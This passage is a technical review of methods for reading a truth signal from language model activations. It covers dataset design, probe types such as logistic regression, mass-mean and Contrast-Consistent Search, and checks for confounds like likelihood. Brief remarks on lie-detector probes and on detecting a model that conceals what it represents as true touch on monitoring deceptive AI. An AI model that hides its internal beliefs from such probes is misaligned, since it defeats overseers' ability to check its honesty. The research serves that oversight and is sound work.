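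Negated statements weaken the link between truth and likelihood. Suppose a set has 100 plain statements about cities and 100 negated ones. A probe for likelihood would get most of the plain ones right and most of the negated ones wrong, so its accuracy would be near 50%. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) takes six topics from the two earlier collections and adds negated statements to each. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, and "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true.

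However, adding negated statements isn't enough, because the rule "call a likely pairing true, and reverse the verdict if the sentence contains 'not'" would classify nearly all the plain and negated city statements correctly. The same rule would accept "The capital of Australia is Sydney". To expose it, a set needs plausible falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions and discredited beliefs from past centuries, and truths that are unlikely as text. Some truths are unlikely because they are too obvious to write down. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7B, another open model from Meta, gave "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" about 400 times the probability of "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", though both have six words.

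A model can also write plausible falsehoods itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B generate 245 factual claims by choosing the most probable word at each step. Human judges rated 49% of them true, but a probe trained on the True-False set rated about 70% true. Azaria and Mitchell took this as a hint that the probe might accept any plausible sentence. They also suspected that the truth of free-form sentences was less clear-cut. For instance, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

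A set of only misconceptions and their corrections would have the opposite flaw, because a probe that labels unlikely sentences as true would do well on it. Researchers therefore need all four kinds of sentence in the example about Australia's capital, as well as a likelihood baseline.

Finally, researchers should confirm that the model knows the facts. Azaria and Mitchell's probe of LLaMA-2-7B reached 92% accuracy on cities but only 69% on chemical elements, and they suspect that the model had read less about elements. If the model doesn't know the facts about an element, a failure there is weak evidence about whether it has a truth signal. *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, used only statements that the tested model judged correctly with high probability. But this filter also removes the model's confident mistakes, which researchers should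 save for a separate test.

### Adding a third label

Even a set that follows all these rules has only two labels, so a probe trained on it will usually call every sentence true or false, including sentences about things the model has never encountered. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace this problem to three assumptions that they consider flawed:

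- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. If so, less support for a statement always means more support for its negation, which leaves no separate place for "the model has no idea".
- The labels match what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on any map, but a model that never read about Bissau may have no view. A probe score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because either the model or the probe could be the one that can't tell.
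- The signal sits at the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the claim is complete at "Latvia", and a probe at the full stop works only if the model carries the result forward.

Some researchers sort test statements by how much support the model's training knowledge gives to each statement and to its negation. If the threshold for each is 0.9, a statement counts as true for the model when its probability is 0.97, false when its negation's probability is 0.97, and neither when both probabilities are 0.5.

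This definition still allows a single axis, since statements of the third kind could lie in the middle. To find out where they lie, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed statements that no model could have learned. They recorded how often three-letter sequences follow one another in real city names and generated new names with the same frequencies. They searched for 500 candidates in a geographical database and on Google, and kept the 219 that appeared in neither. One resulting statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". They did the same for medicines and word definitions. Including real statements and negations, the three sets have 22,655 sentences.

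Their probe, sAwMIL, looks at every token in a sentence:

1. It treats the sentence as a bag of activation vectors, one per token. To build an "is-true" detector, a first linear classifier assumes that a true sentence contains at least one token carrying the signal and that all tokens in other sentences lack it.
2. This classifier scores the tokens in the true sentences. Only high-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia", keep a positive label.
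3. A second linear classifier learns from these relabelled tokens.
4. The researchers build "is-false" and "is-neither" detectors in the same way, then convert the three scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

Conformal prediction then decides when the probe should abstain. Suppose the probabilities are 0.80 for true, 0.15 for false and 0.05 for neither. Each label y gets a score for how badly it fits:

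(1 − (p(y) − highest other probability)) / 2

The score is 0.175 for true, 0.825 for false and 0.875 for neither. The researchers compute the same score for the correct labels of statements they have held back, and reject a label if at most about 10% of those scores are as high as its own. If exactly one label remains, the probe gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains. The remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee requires new statements to come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, so it doesn't hold when a probe is moved to a new subject.

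Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They applied conformal prediction to two-way probes as well, which should have made the probes abstain on invented statements. But the probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, so the statements did not collect in the middle of the axis.

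The three-way probe did much better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 on new city statements, 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on definitions when trained on city statements. Training on definitions transferred better, with scores of 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted the activations just before the last part of a statement along the "is-true" direction. This changed the probability of the correct ending more than the probability of a random one, and the difference was nearly three times as large as with a simple two-way probe.

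Part of the advantage comes from the training data, because the two-way probes were trained without any invented statements. A plain three-way classifier that used only the last token also clearly outperformed them in tests at that position. The true and false labels for real cities and medicines still came from databases, so the study's second objection still partly applies to the study itself.

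Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the models, because the "is-true" and "is-false" directions do not point in exactly opposite ways. But their training method could produce this result even if truth had a single axis. Both detectors must reject invented statements, so both have a reason to look for real names. Let t be a truth direction and f a direction for familiar names, at right angles and of length 1. The detectors might then learn t + f and −t + f, whose dot product is

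(t + f) · (−t + f) = −1 + 1 = 0

These two directions are at right angles, although truth and falsehood are exact opposites along t. The study therefore shows that a two-way probe misses something. This could be a third truth value or simply whether the model recognises the names.

Some philosophers would also dispute the third label. Under Bertrand Russell's analysis, a claim about the location of a city that doesn't exist is false, so a model that answers "false" about Staakess isn't clearly wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use invented names as a stand-in for missing knowledge and say that this needs further validation. A good test would be a sentence with familiar words and no known answer, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even."

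### Moving fiction and invented facts across the boundary

Fictional statements are also not true of the real world, but a model may know the names in them well. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared fictional statements with invented ones in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Their fictional statements include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry". Most of the real and invented statements came from the Trilemma sets.

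The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabeled either the invented or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many factually true statements it no longer classified as true. As a control, they relabeled random vectors whose statistics were similar to those of the models' activations. The table gives the share of judgments on true test statements that flipped, pooled over 16 open models.

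| Subject | Invented statements moved | Fiction moved | Random vectors moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The effect is large only for word definitions, where the retrained probe rejected 3,233 of the 6,915 statements it had previously accepted, or 47%. For cities, invented statements had little more effect than random vectors. The original probe was also weakest on definitions, accepting only 70% of the true ones, compared with 94% for cities. The number of statements moved may matter too. The set has about 3,500 invented definitions and only about 2,470 true ones, so most of the new "true" class was invented. But when fictional statements are moved instead, they make up about half of the enlarged class and change far fewer judgments, so class size alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

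Dies and colleagues suggest an explanation based on where the statements lie in activation space. Fictional statements form a cluster away from real ones, so a probe can accept the whole cluster without moving its boundary much near the real statements. Invented statements lie close to both true and false ones, so a boundary that includes them must cut through real statements. They think the models learned to represent the fictional places and words as a distinct kind of content because these appeared in training, but have no such representation for names that did not.

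Style may be a confound, because the invented names copied the letter patterns of real names and the fictional names did not. Dies and colleagues later extended the study to 21 models and added invented statements that match the letter patterns of fiction. Unfamiliar statements still generally caused more flips.

Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so these flips show how fragile the probe's boundary is, not a change in the model's judgments. Dies and colleagues therefore also put the moved statements at the start of a prompt and asked the models about true statements. Invented material flipped 36% of judgments on cities, 27% on medicines and 21% on definitions, compared with 26%, 25% and 18% for fiction. Invented material again caused more flips than fiction, but the gap was much smaller than with the probes, so most of the flips in the models' answers don't depend on whether the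 material is familiar.

To say whether familiarity could stand in for truth, it helps to separate familiar names from familiar pairings of names.

| Statement | Familiar names | Familiar pairing | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Surat is located in India. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. | Yes | No | No |
| The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | No | No | No real-world answer |
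| The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | Yes | Yes | Only in the story |
| If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck. | Yes | Yes | No |

Probes could separate the Surat and Palembang statements by recognizing familiar pairings, but not by recognizing familiar names, since both statements use real places. The fictional statements might have revealed whether the original probe relies on familiar pairings, but Dies and colleagues labelled fiction "not true" when they trained it, so it had already learned to reject such sentences. A better test would be to train a probe only on statements about the real world, like the Surat and Palembang ones, and then give it the Bikini Bottom and broken mirror statements. A probe that tracks familiar pairings would accept both.

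## Reading truth from a model's activations

Researchers start with labelled statements and record the model's activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a probe to some of the statements and test it on the rest. The layer, the token and the fitting method each affect the probe's score, so two studies of the same model can get different results.

### Choosing the layer and the token

Marks and Tegmark used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another, to find which activations to read. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true or false. They then ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. They reran the Chicago version many times. Each time, they replaced the activations at one token and one layer with those from the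 Toronto version and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

Three places had a large effect: the city name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. The activations at the name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer. The end of the statement is therefore the most likely place to encode whether the whole statement is true, so Marks and Tegmark put their probes there, at the full stop in layer 15. However, the right place to probe depends on the model. In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop mattered for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations.

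Another advantage of reading at the full stop is that, before the first layer, its vector is the same in every sentence, so a probe there must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If the sentence has no full stop, its last token is the word that makes it true or false, and the probe can learn something about the word itself. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.534 before the first layer for sentences without a full stop, across six small models.

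Another way to choose the layer, which takes less computation, is to compare the distance between the activations of true and false statements with the spread inside each group. *Truth is Universal* computes the ratio of between-group to within-group variance at every layer and chooses the layer where it is highest, which was layer 12 in LLaMA-3-8B, 13 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Gemma-7B. True and false statements separate in later layers when the sentences are more complicated, such as those that join two claims with "and".

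Researchers should choose the layer without looking at the test statements, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. Vicidomini estimated this effect by randomly swapping "true" and "false" within 45 pairs of statements and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The average AUROC was 0.588, even though the labels were now meaningless. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which studies whether probes still work when statements are reworded, takes a similar precaution by choosing the layer using the original sentences and keeping it for the altered ones.

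Activations are quick to collect. *Truth is Universal* processed about 45,000 statements with LLaMA-3-8B in under two hours on one graphics card, producing a vector of 4,096 numbers for each statement. The paper then subtracted the average vector for each topic so that the probe could not use differences between topics, such as cities and animals.

### Fitting a direction

Logistic regression, the most common method, uses the formula p = σ(w · x + b) and looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

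−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A true statement costs 0.01 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.99, but 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. A typical recent recipe comes from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026): centre the activations, drop the constant b, take 1,000 small steps that reduce the cost on 70% of the statements, and test on the other 30%.

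Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method that needs no optimisation. They average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and use the difference as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new statement is θ · x. They call this a mass-mean probe.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three true and three false statements have the activations in this table.

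| Label | Activation | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (5, 2) | 12 | 22 |
| True | (2, 4) | 8 | 12 |
| True | (2, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| False | (1, 3) | 5 | 7 |
| False | (2, −1) | 3 | 7 |
| False | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The average of the true activations is (3, 2) and the average of the false ones is (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 1). The first statement's score is 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 12. The AUROC is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement has the higher score. This holds for eight of the nine pairs, all except the true statement with a score of 4 and the false one with a score of 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. To classify the statements, the probe also needs a threshold. The averages score 8 and 3, so a natural choice is the midpoint, 5.5, which classifies five of the six statements correctly.

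Logistic regression would do better on these points. If trained long enough with no penalty on large weights, it converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which here is (4, 1). Every true statement then scores above every false one, so the AUROC is 1.

But a direction that fits the training statements better may be a worse estimate of the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which another feature varies among the statements and its direction overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, which helps with statements of the same kind but may not help with others. A mass-mean probe can make a similar correction by scoring statements with θ · Σ⁻¹x, where Σ describes how the activations spread around their averages. Marks and Tegmark use this correction only when the test statements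 come from the same dataset as the training statements. The uncorrected mass-mean direction also changed the model's answers more than the logistic regression direction did in most of their steering tests.

### A small neural network

Azaria and Mitchell did not assume that truth lies along a direction. Their probe passes the activations through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), h₃ = ReLU(W₃h₂ + b₃), p = σ(w · h₃ + b)

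ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the network learn rules that no single direction can express, such as "true if exactly one of these two features is present".

With 4,096 inputs, the network has about 1.1 million adjustable numbers, while a linear probe has about 4,100. The network is therefore flexible enough that it might construct a distinction the language model never made. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. On statements about animals, the AUROC of four kinds of probe, including this network, fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes depended on what the model had learned.

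The extra flexibility also seems to bring little benefit. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and another linear method were the most accurate of four probe types, and a neural network did worse.

### A method without truth labels

People label the training statements for all of these probes, so the probes can learn people's mistakes and are hard to train on questions that nobody can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

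CCS starts from a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives the versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

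consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Without the confidence loss, the probe could give every version 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless. The confidence loss gives that solution a total loss of 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

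Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves both losses unchanged, so CCS can divide the answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions, and suggested that sentences joined with "and" could be used to identify the true group without labels. A deeper problem is that the losses don't distinguish truth from common belief, since both can be coherent.

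### Asking the model

An alternative to reading activations is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show a model a question and a proposed answer, then ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). Measuring it requires no probe, but the result depends on how the request is worded and whether the model answers honestly. An activation probe that is no more accurate than P(True) is poor evidence that the model has knowledge its output doesn't show, though the probe may still be useful for a model that conceals what it represents as true.

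Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, measuring P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. When the proposed answers came from multiple-choice tests, the largest model's P(True) was close to the actual share of correct answers, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The models had more trouble judging their own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. It improved when the prompt included 20 solved examples and, on short answers, when the model saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

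Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models rate their own answers as more plausible than answers from other sources. If so, a test with randomly chosen wrong answers will overstate how well P(True) detects hallucinations.

### The founding results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Its gain over the models' own answers varied widely, from 12.7 percentage points for T5 to minus 2.2 for RoBERTa. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

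These figures were encouraging for a method without labels, but many of the questions were not about facts. For example, whether a review is positive depends on the text in the prompt, so a probe can classify it correctly without any signal for truth about the world.

Azaria and Mitchell moved to factual statements in 2023. For each of the six topics in their True-False dataset, they trained their network on the other five and tested it on the one left out. At layer 20 of OPT-6.7B, its accuracy was 81% on cities and companies, 73% on inventions, 68% on scientific facts, 62% on chemical elements and 61% on animals. The average was 71%, compared with 65% at the middle layer and 64% at the last. For LLaMA-2-7B, the average was 83%.

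They also tried to get the same information from OPT-6.7B's output. When they gave the model three or five examples and asked it to label statements, its accuracy was about 54%, barely better than chance. Comparing the probability of a statement after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" gave 56%. The model's activations clearly held information that these prompts failed to extract. However, OPT-6.7B had no post-training as an assistant, so it may have been unusually bad at answering the request.

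Later that year, Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes trained on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", would transfer to Spanish translations, an almost unrelated subject. Logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS probes all reached above 95% accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. It is hard to see what feature other than something like truth would link "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" to the meaning of a Spanish word.

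Transfer improved with model size. In LLaMA-2-7B, the comparisons clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated clearly, but the direction for "larger than" was the reverse of that for "smaller than". In the 70B model, the two directions lined up in a plot of the activations.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) lists some of the accuracies behind this pattern. A mass-mean probe trained only on "larger than" statements got 7% of the "smaller than" statements right in the 13B model, which means it had nearly all of them backwards, and 55% in the 70B model, which is close to guessing. Training on statements about cities together with their negations worked far better, with accuracy on negated translations of 96% in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model. A classifier that saw only the words got 50% on the same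 test.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent narrower concepts, such as a close association between a city and a country, and that larger models also represent more general ones. However, all the models they tested came from one family, and the larger ones also had better factual knowledge.

### One direction for truth and one for polarity

By 2024, researchers knew that probes trained only on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* explains this failure with two directions. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true whether or not the sentence is negated. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but the order is reversed for negated statements. The activation of a statement is approximately

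a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The researchers use least squares to find the directions t_G and t_P that bring the right-hand side as close as possible to the recorded activations.

| Statement | τ | p | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
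| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

Both sentences about France have a positive t_P component, although only one is true. So t_P tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not", which for cities is nearly the same as whether the two names usually appear together.

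The equation also predicts when transfer will fail. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds a multiple of t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the step from false to true is a multiple of t_G − t_P. The probe gets these right on average only if the two vectors have a positive dot product:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe transfers to negated statements. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if t_P is longer, it mislabels most of them.

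In LLaMA-3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements about six topics. The two directions accounted for most of the truth-related variation between group averages, and adding German sentences or sentences with "and" or "or" revealed no third direction of similar importance. The researchers found the same structure in five other LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. But true and false statements about cities remained separable after the researchers removed both directions, so the model also had signals specific to that topic.

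On topics left out of training, logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy, a new probe based on t_G reached 93.9%, mass-mean reached 92.2% and CCS reached 84.8%. Some of the remaining errors came from the threshold rather than the direction. The new probe misclassified roughly 200 statements about cities, all of them false, because the threshold it had learned on other topics was in the wrong place, even though t_G perfectly separated true from false statements on that topic. Flagging individual statements therefore requires both a direction and a threshold that transfer to new topics.

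A recent application also shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable detector. *Social Priors* (2026) fits t_G once on Qwen3-32B, then applies it to 15 fine-tuned versions of that model. The AUROC on new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold where the probe labelled only 1% of false statements as true, it typically identified just half of the true ones.

### Which models have a consistent direction

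*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) asks whether the failure on negated statements comes from the probe or the model. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on their negations. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
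| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probe. The researchers conclude that only capable models have consistent truth directions. Their threshold for success is low, though, and a model that misses it may still have a general direction. *Truth is Universal* found t_G in LLaMA-2-13B-chat, one of the models in which transfer failed on two topics. In terms of that paper's equation, the trend in the table could mean that t_P shrinks relative to t_G as models improve.

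Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to question answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of trivia questions correctly. The probe classified 80.3% of the model's answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct, an improvement over the model's overall accuracy. These figures imply that the probe classified about 93% of the correct answers as true, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

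### How far one direction goes

Vicidomini's study, published in July 2026, measures how much of the signal a single axis captures. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, it subtracts one activation vector from the other. The axis is the direction along which these differences are largest, and the study compares it with a logistic probe. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are AUROCs on pairs left out of the fit.

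| Statements | Single axis | Logistic probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, such as the native language of minor historical figures, and the model completed only 32% of a sample of them correctly. Vicidomini concludes that a model represents truth mostly along one direction for facts it has learned, and along more directions as the share of facts it hasn't learned grows.

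AUROC drops sharply from common to obscure facts for both methods, but the gap between them grows by only 0.011, and one of the two figures comes from just 45 pairs. A comparison of 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters gives mixed support. Vicidomini reports that within each family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. This holds for the two Llama 3.2 models, where the share rises from 36% to 42% and the gap falls from 0.141 to 0.118. It does not hold for the Gemma and Granite pairs, and the smallest Qwen model has both a smaller share of known facts and a smaller gap than the next one up.

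A logistic probe also scores every statement along one direction, so its advantage can't show that truth needs several directions. The advantage shows that the direction with the largest differences is not the one that best separates true from false, as with (2, 1) and (4, 1) in the worked example. On the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the logistic probe did almost as well as on CounterFact alone.

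That result doesn't establish a shared truth signal either. If one direction works only for CounterFact and another only for TruthfulQA, their sum is a single direction that could separate true from false statements in both sets. A probe trained on a mixture can therefore succeed without any general signal, so transfer to a subject left out of training is the stronger test.

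## Checking whether the probe reads wording or likelihood instead

A probe that transfers to a new subject may still be detecting a property other than truth that correlates with truth in both subjects. Researchers have checked for several such properties, including wording, likelihood and the plausibility of the events described.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann ran one of the first such checks. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe for LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters, and negated some of the statements about science and companies to get sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the accuracy of the best of ten probes at three layers.

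| Test statements | Training data | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Other subjects | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated science | Other subjects, no negations | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated science | All subjects, plus negated company statements | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | Other subjects | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies | Other subjects, no negations | 56% | 46% | 43% |
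| Negated companies | All subjects, plus negated science statements | 57% | 63% | 60% |

A probe that ignored "not" would classify each negated statement the same way as the plain version. Since it got about 82% of the plain science statements right, it would then get about 18% of the negated ones right. Actual accuracy was 37% to 41%, between that and guessing, so the negation did change the scores, but not reliably enough to reverse the classifications.

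Adding negations to the training data helped less than one might expect. Probes trained on the plain version of every science fact in the test, plus 550 negated statements about companies, still classified at most 60% of the negated science statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that matches truth only on sentences like those in the training set, such as "true and contains no negation". They compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by whether the picture shows grass or sand.

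The failure is in the trained probes, and the model may still have the information. *Truth is Universal* later explained the failure with its general and polarity-sensitive directions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* trained and tested new probes on negated statements, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. These probes separated true statements from false ones just as well as probes for the plain statements did.

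### Methods that use no labels

Burns and colleagues motivated Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) by arguing that few features other than truth would be consistent across a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on LLaMA-30B with pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The CCS probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Accuracy cannot fall below 50% because the researchers pick the better of the two ways to assign "true" and "false" to a probe's outputs.

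At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect "not", which satisfies both CCS losses because the two outputs add up to about 1 and each is close to 0 or 1. Subtracting each group's average activation is supposed to remove this difference, but this probe was a small neural network, which can use differences that remain after the averages are equal.

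Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the same thing can happen with any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with

p⁺ = h, p⁻ = 1 − h

For "Are cats mammals?", p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, so the consistency loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 and the confidence loss is min(1, 0)² = 0. For a question about Rome, p⁺ is 0 and p⁻ is 1, so both losses are again 0. The probe gets a perfect score even though its answers depend only on whether the question mentions an animal.

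A second theorem shows that any trained probe can be converted into one that divides the questions into any two chosen groups and has the same loss. The conversion replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ for every question the original probe puts in the wrong group. The result holds for a version of the loss that Farquhar and colleagues corrected to treat 0 and 1 symmetrically.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and two 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's T5. They compared CCS with two standard methods that also need no labels: principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which sorts activations into clusters.

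In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for principal component analysis, k-means and CCS. The first two methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values.

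A more realistic version inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the methods had found a representation of what Alice believes, because a feature that tracks whether a word such as "positive" appears twice in the prompt would give the same result.

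Their third experiment avoids that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the test item. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. The other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

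Using labels solved the problem in these experiments. Logistic regression worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer, and the methods without labels had picked up a more prominent feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods without labels to have similar trouble even with more consistency checks, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. But labels can't separate truth from a property that coincides with it on every training statement, as likelihood nearly does in many training sets.

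### Likelihood

Marks and Tegmark tested probes trained to detect likelihood, using their "likely" set of 10,000 non-factual texts with likely or unlikely endings. These probes were accurate on Spanish translations, where the true statements are usually the likely ones, but worse than chance on sets where truth and likelihood are opposed, such as negated translations. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations had done well on negated translations, so they can't have been detecting likelihood alone.

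The rule that accepts familiar pairings and reverses the verdict after "not" survives this test, but a linear probe can't apply that rule by itself. It can only add a score for the pairing to a score for "not", so these two totals are always equal:

(familiar pairing, plain) + (unfamiliar pairing, negated) = (unfamiliar pairing, plain) + (familiar pairing, negated)

For cities, both statements on the left are true and both on the right are false, so the probe can't rank the two true ones above the two false ones. If a linear probe nevertheless works on plain and negated statements together, the model must already have combined the pairing with the negation. This is evidence that the model computes something closer to truth than to likelihood, but it could still be computing agreement with familiar pairings. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't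 separate true statements from "commonly believed" ones.

Probes for lying have done worse on this kind of check. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on three datasets in which truth conflicts with a possible confounder. Many of the probes strongly tracked the response's likelihood, or whether it followed the instructions, because these properties had correlated with truth in the probes' training data. Lennart Bürger, a co-author of the study, also defended truth directions as first author of *Truth is Universal*.

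### Plausible events and valid arguments

The "likely" set measures how expected the last token is, but a sentence can also be plausible because it describes something that could easily happen. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was more likely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

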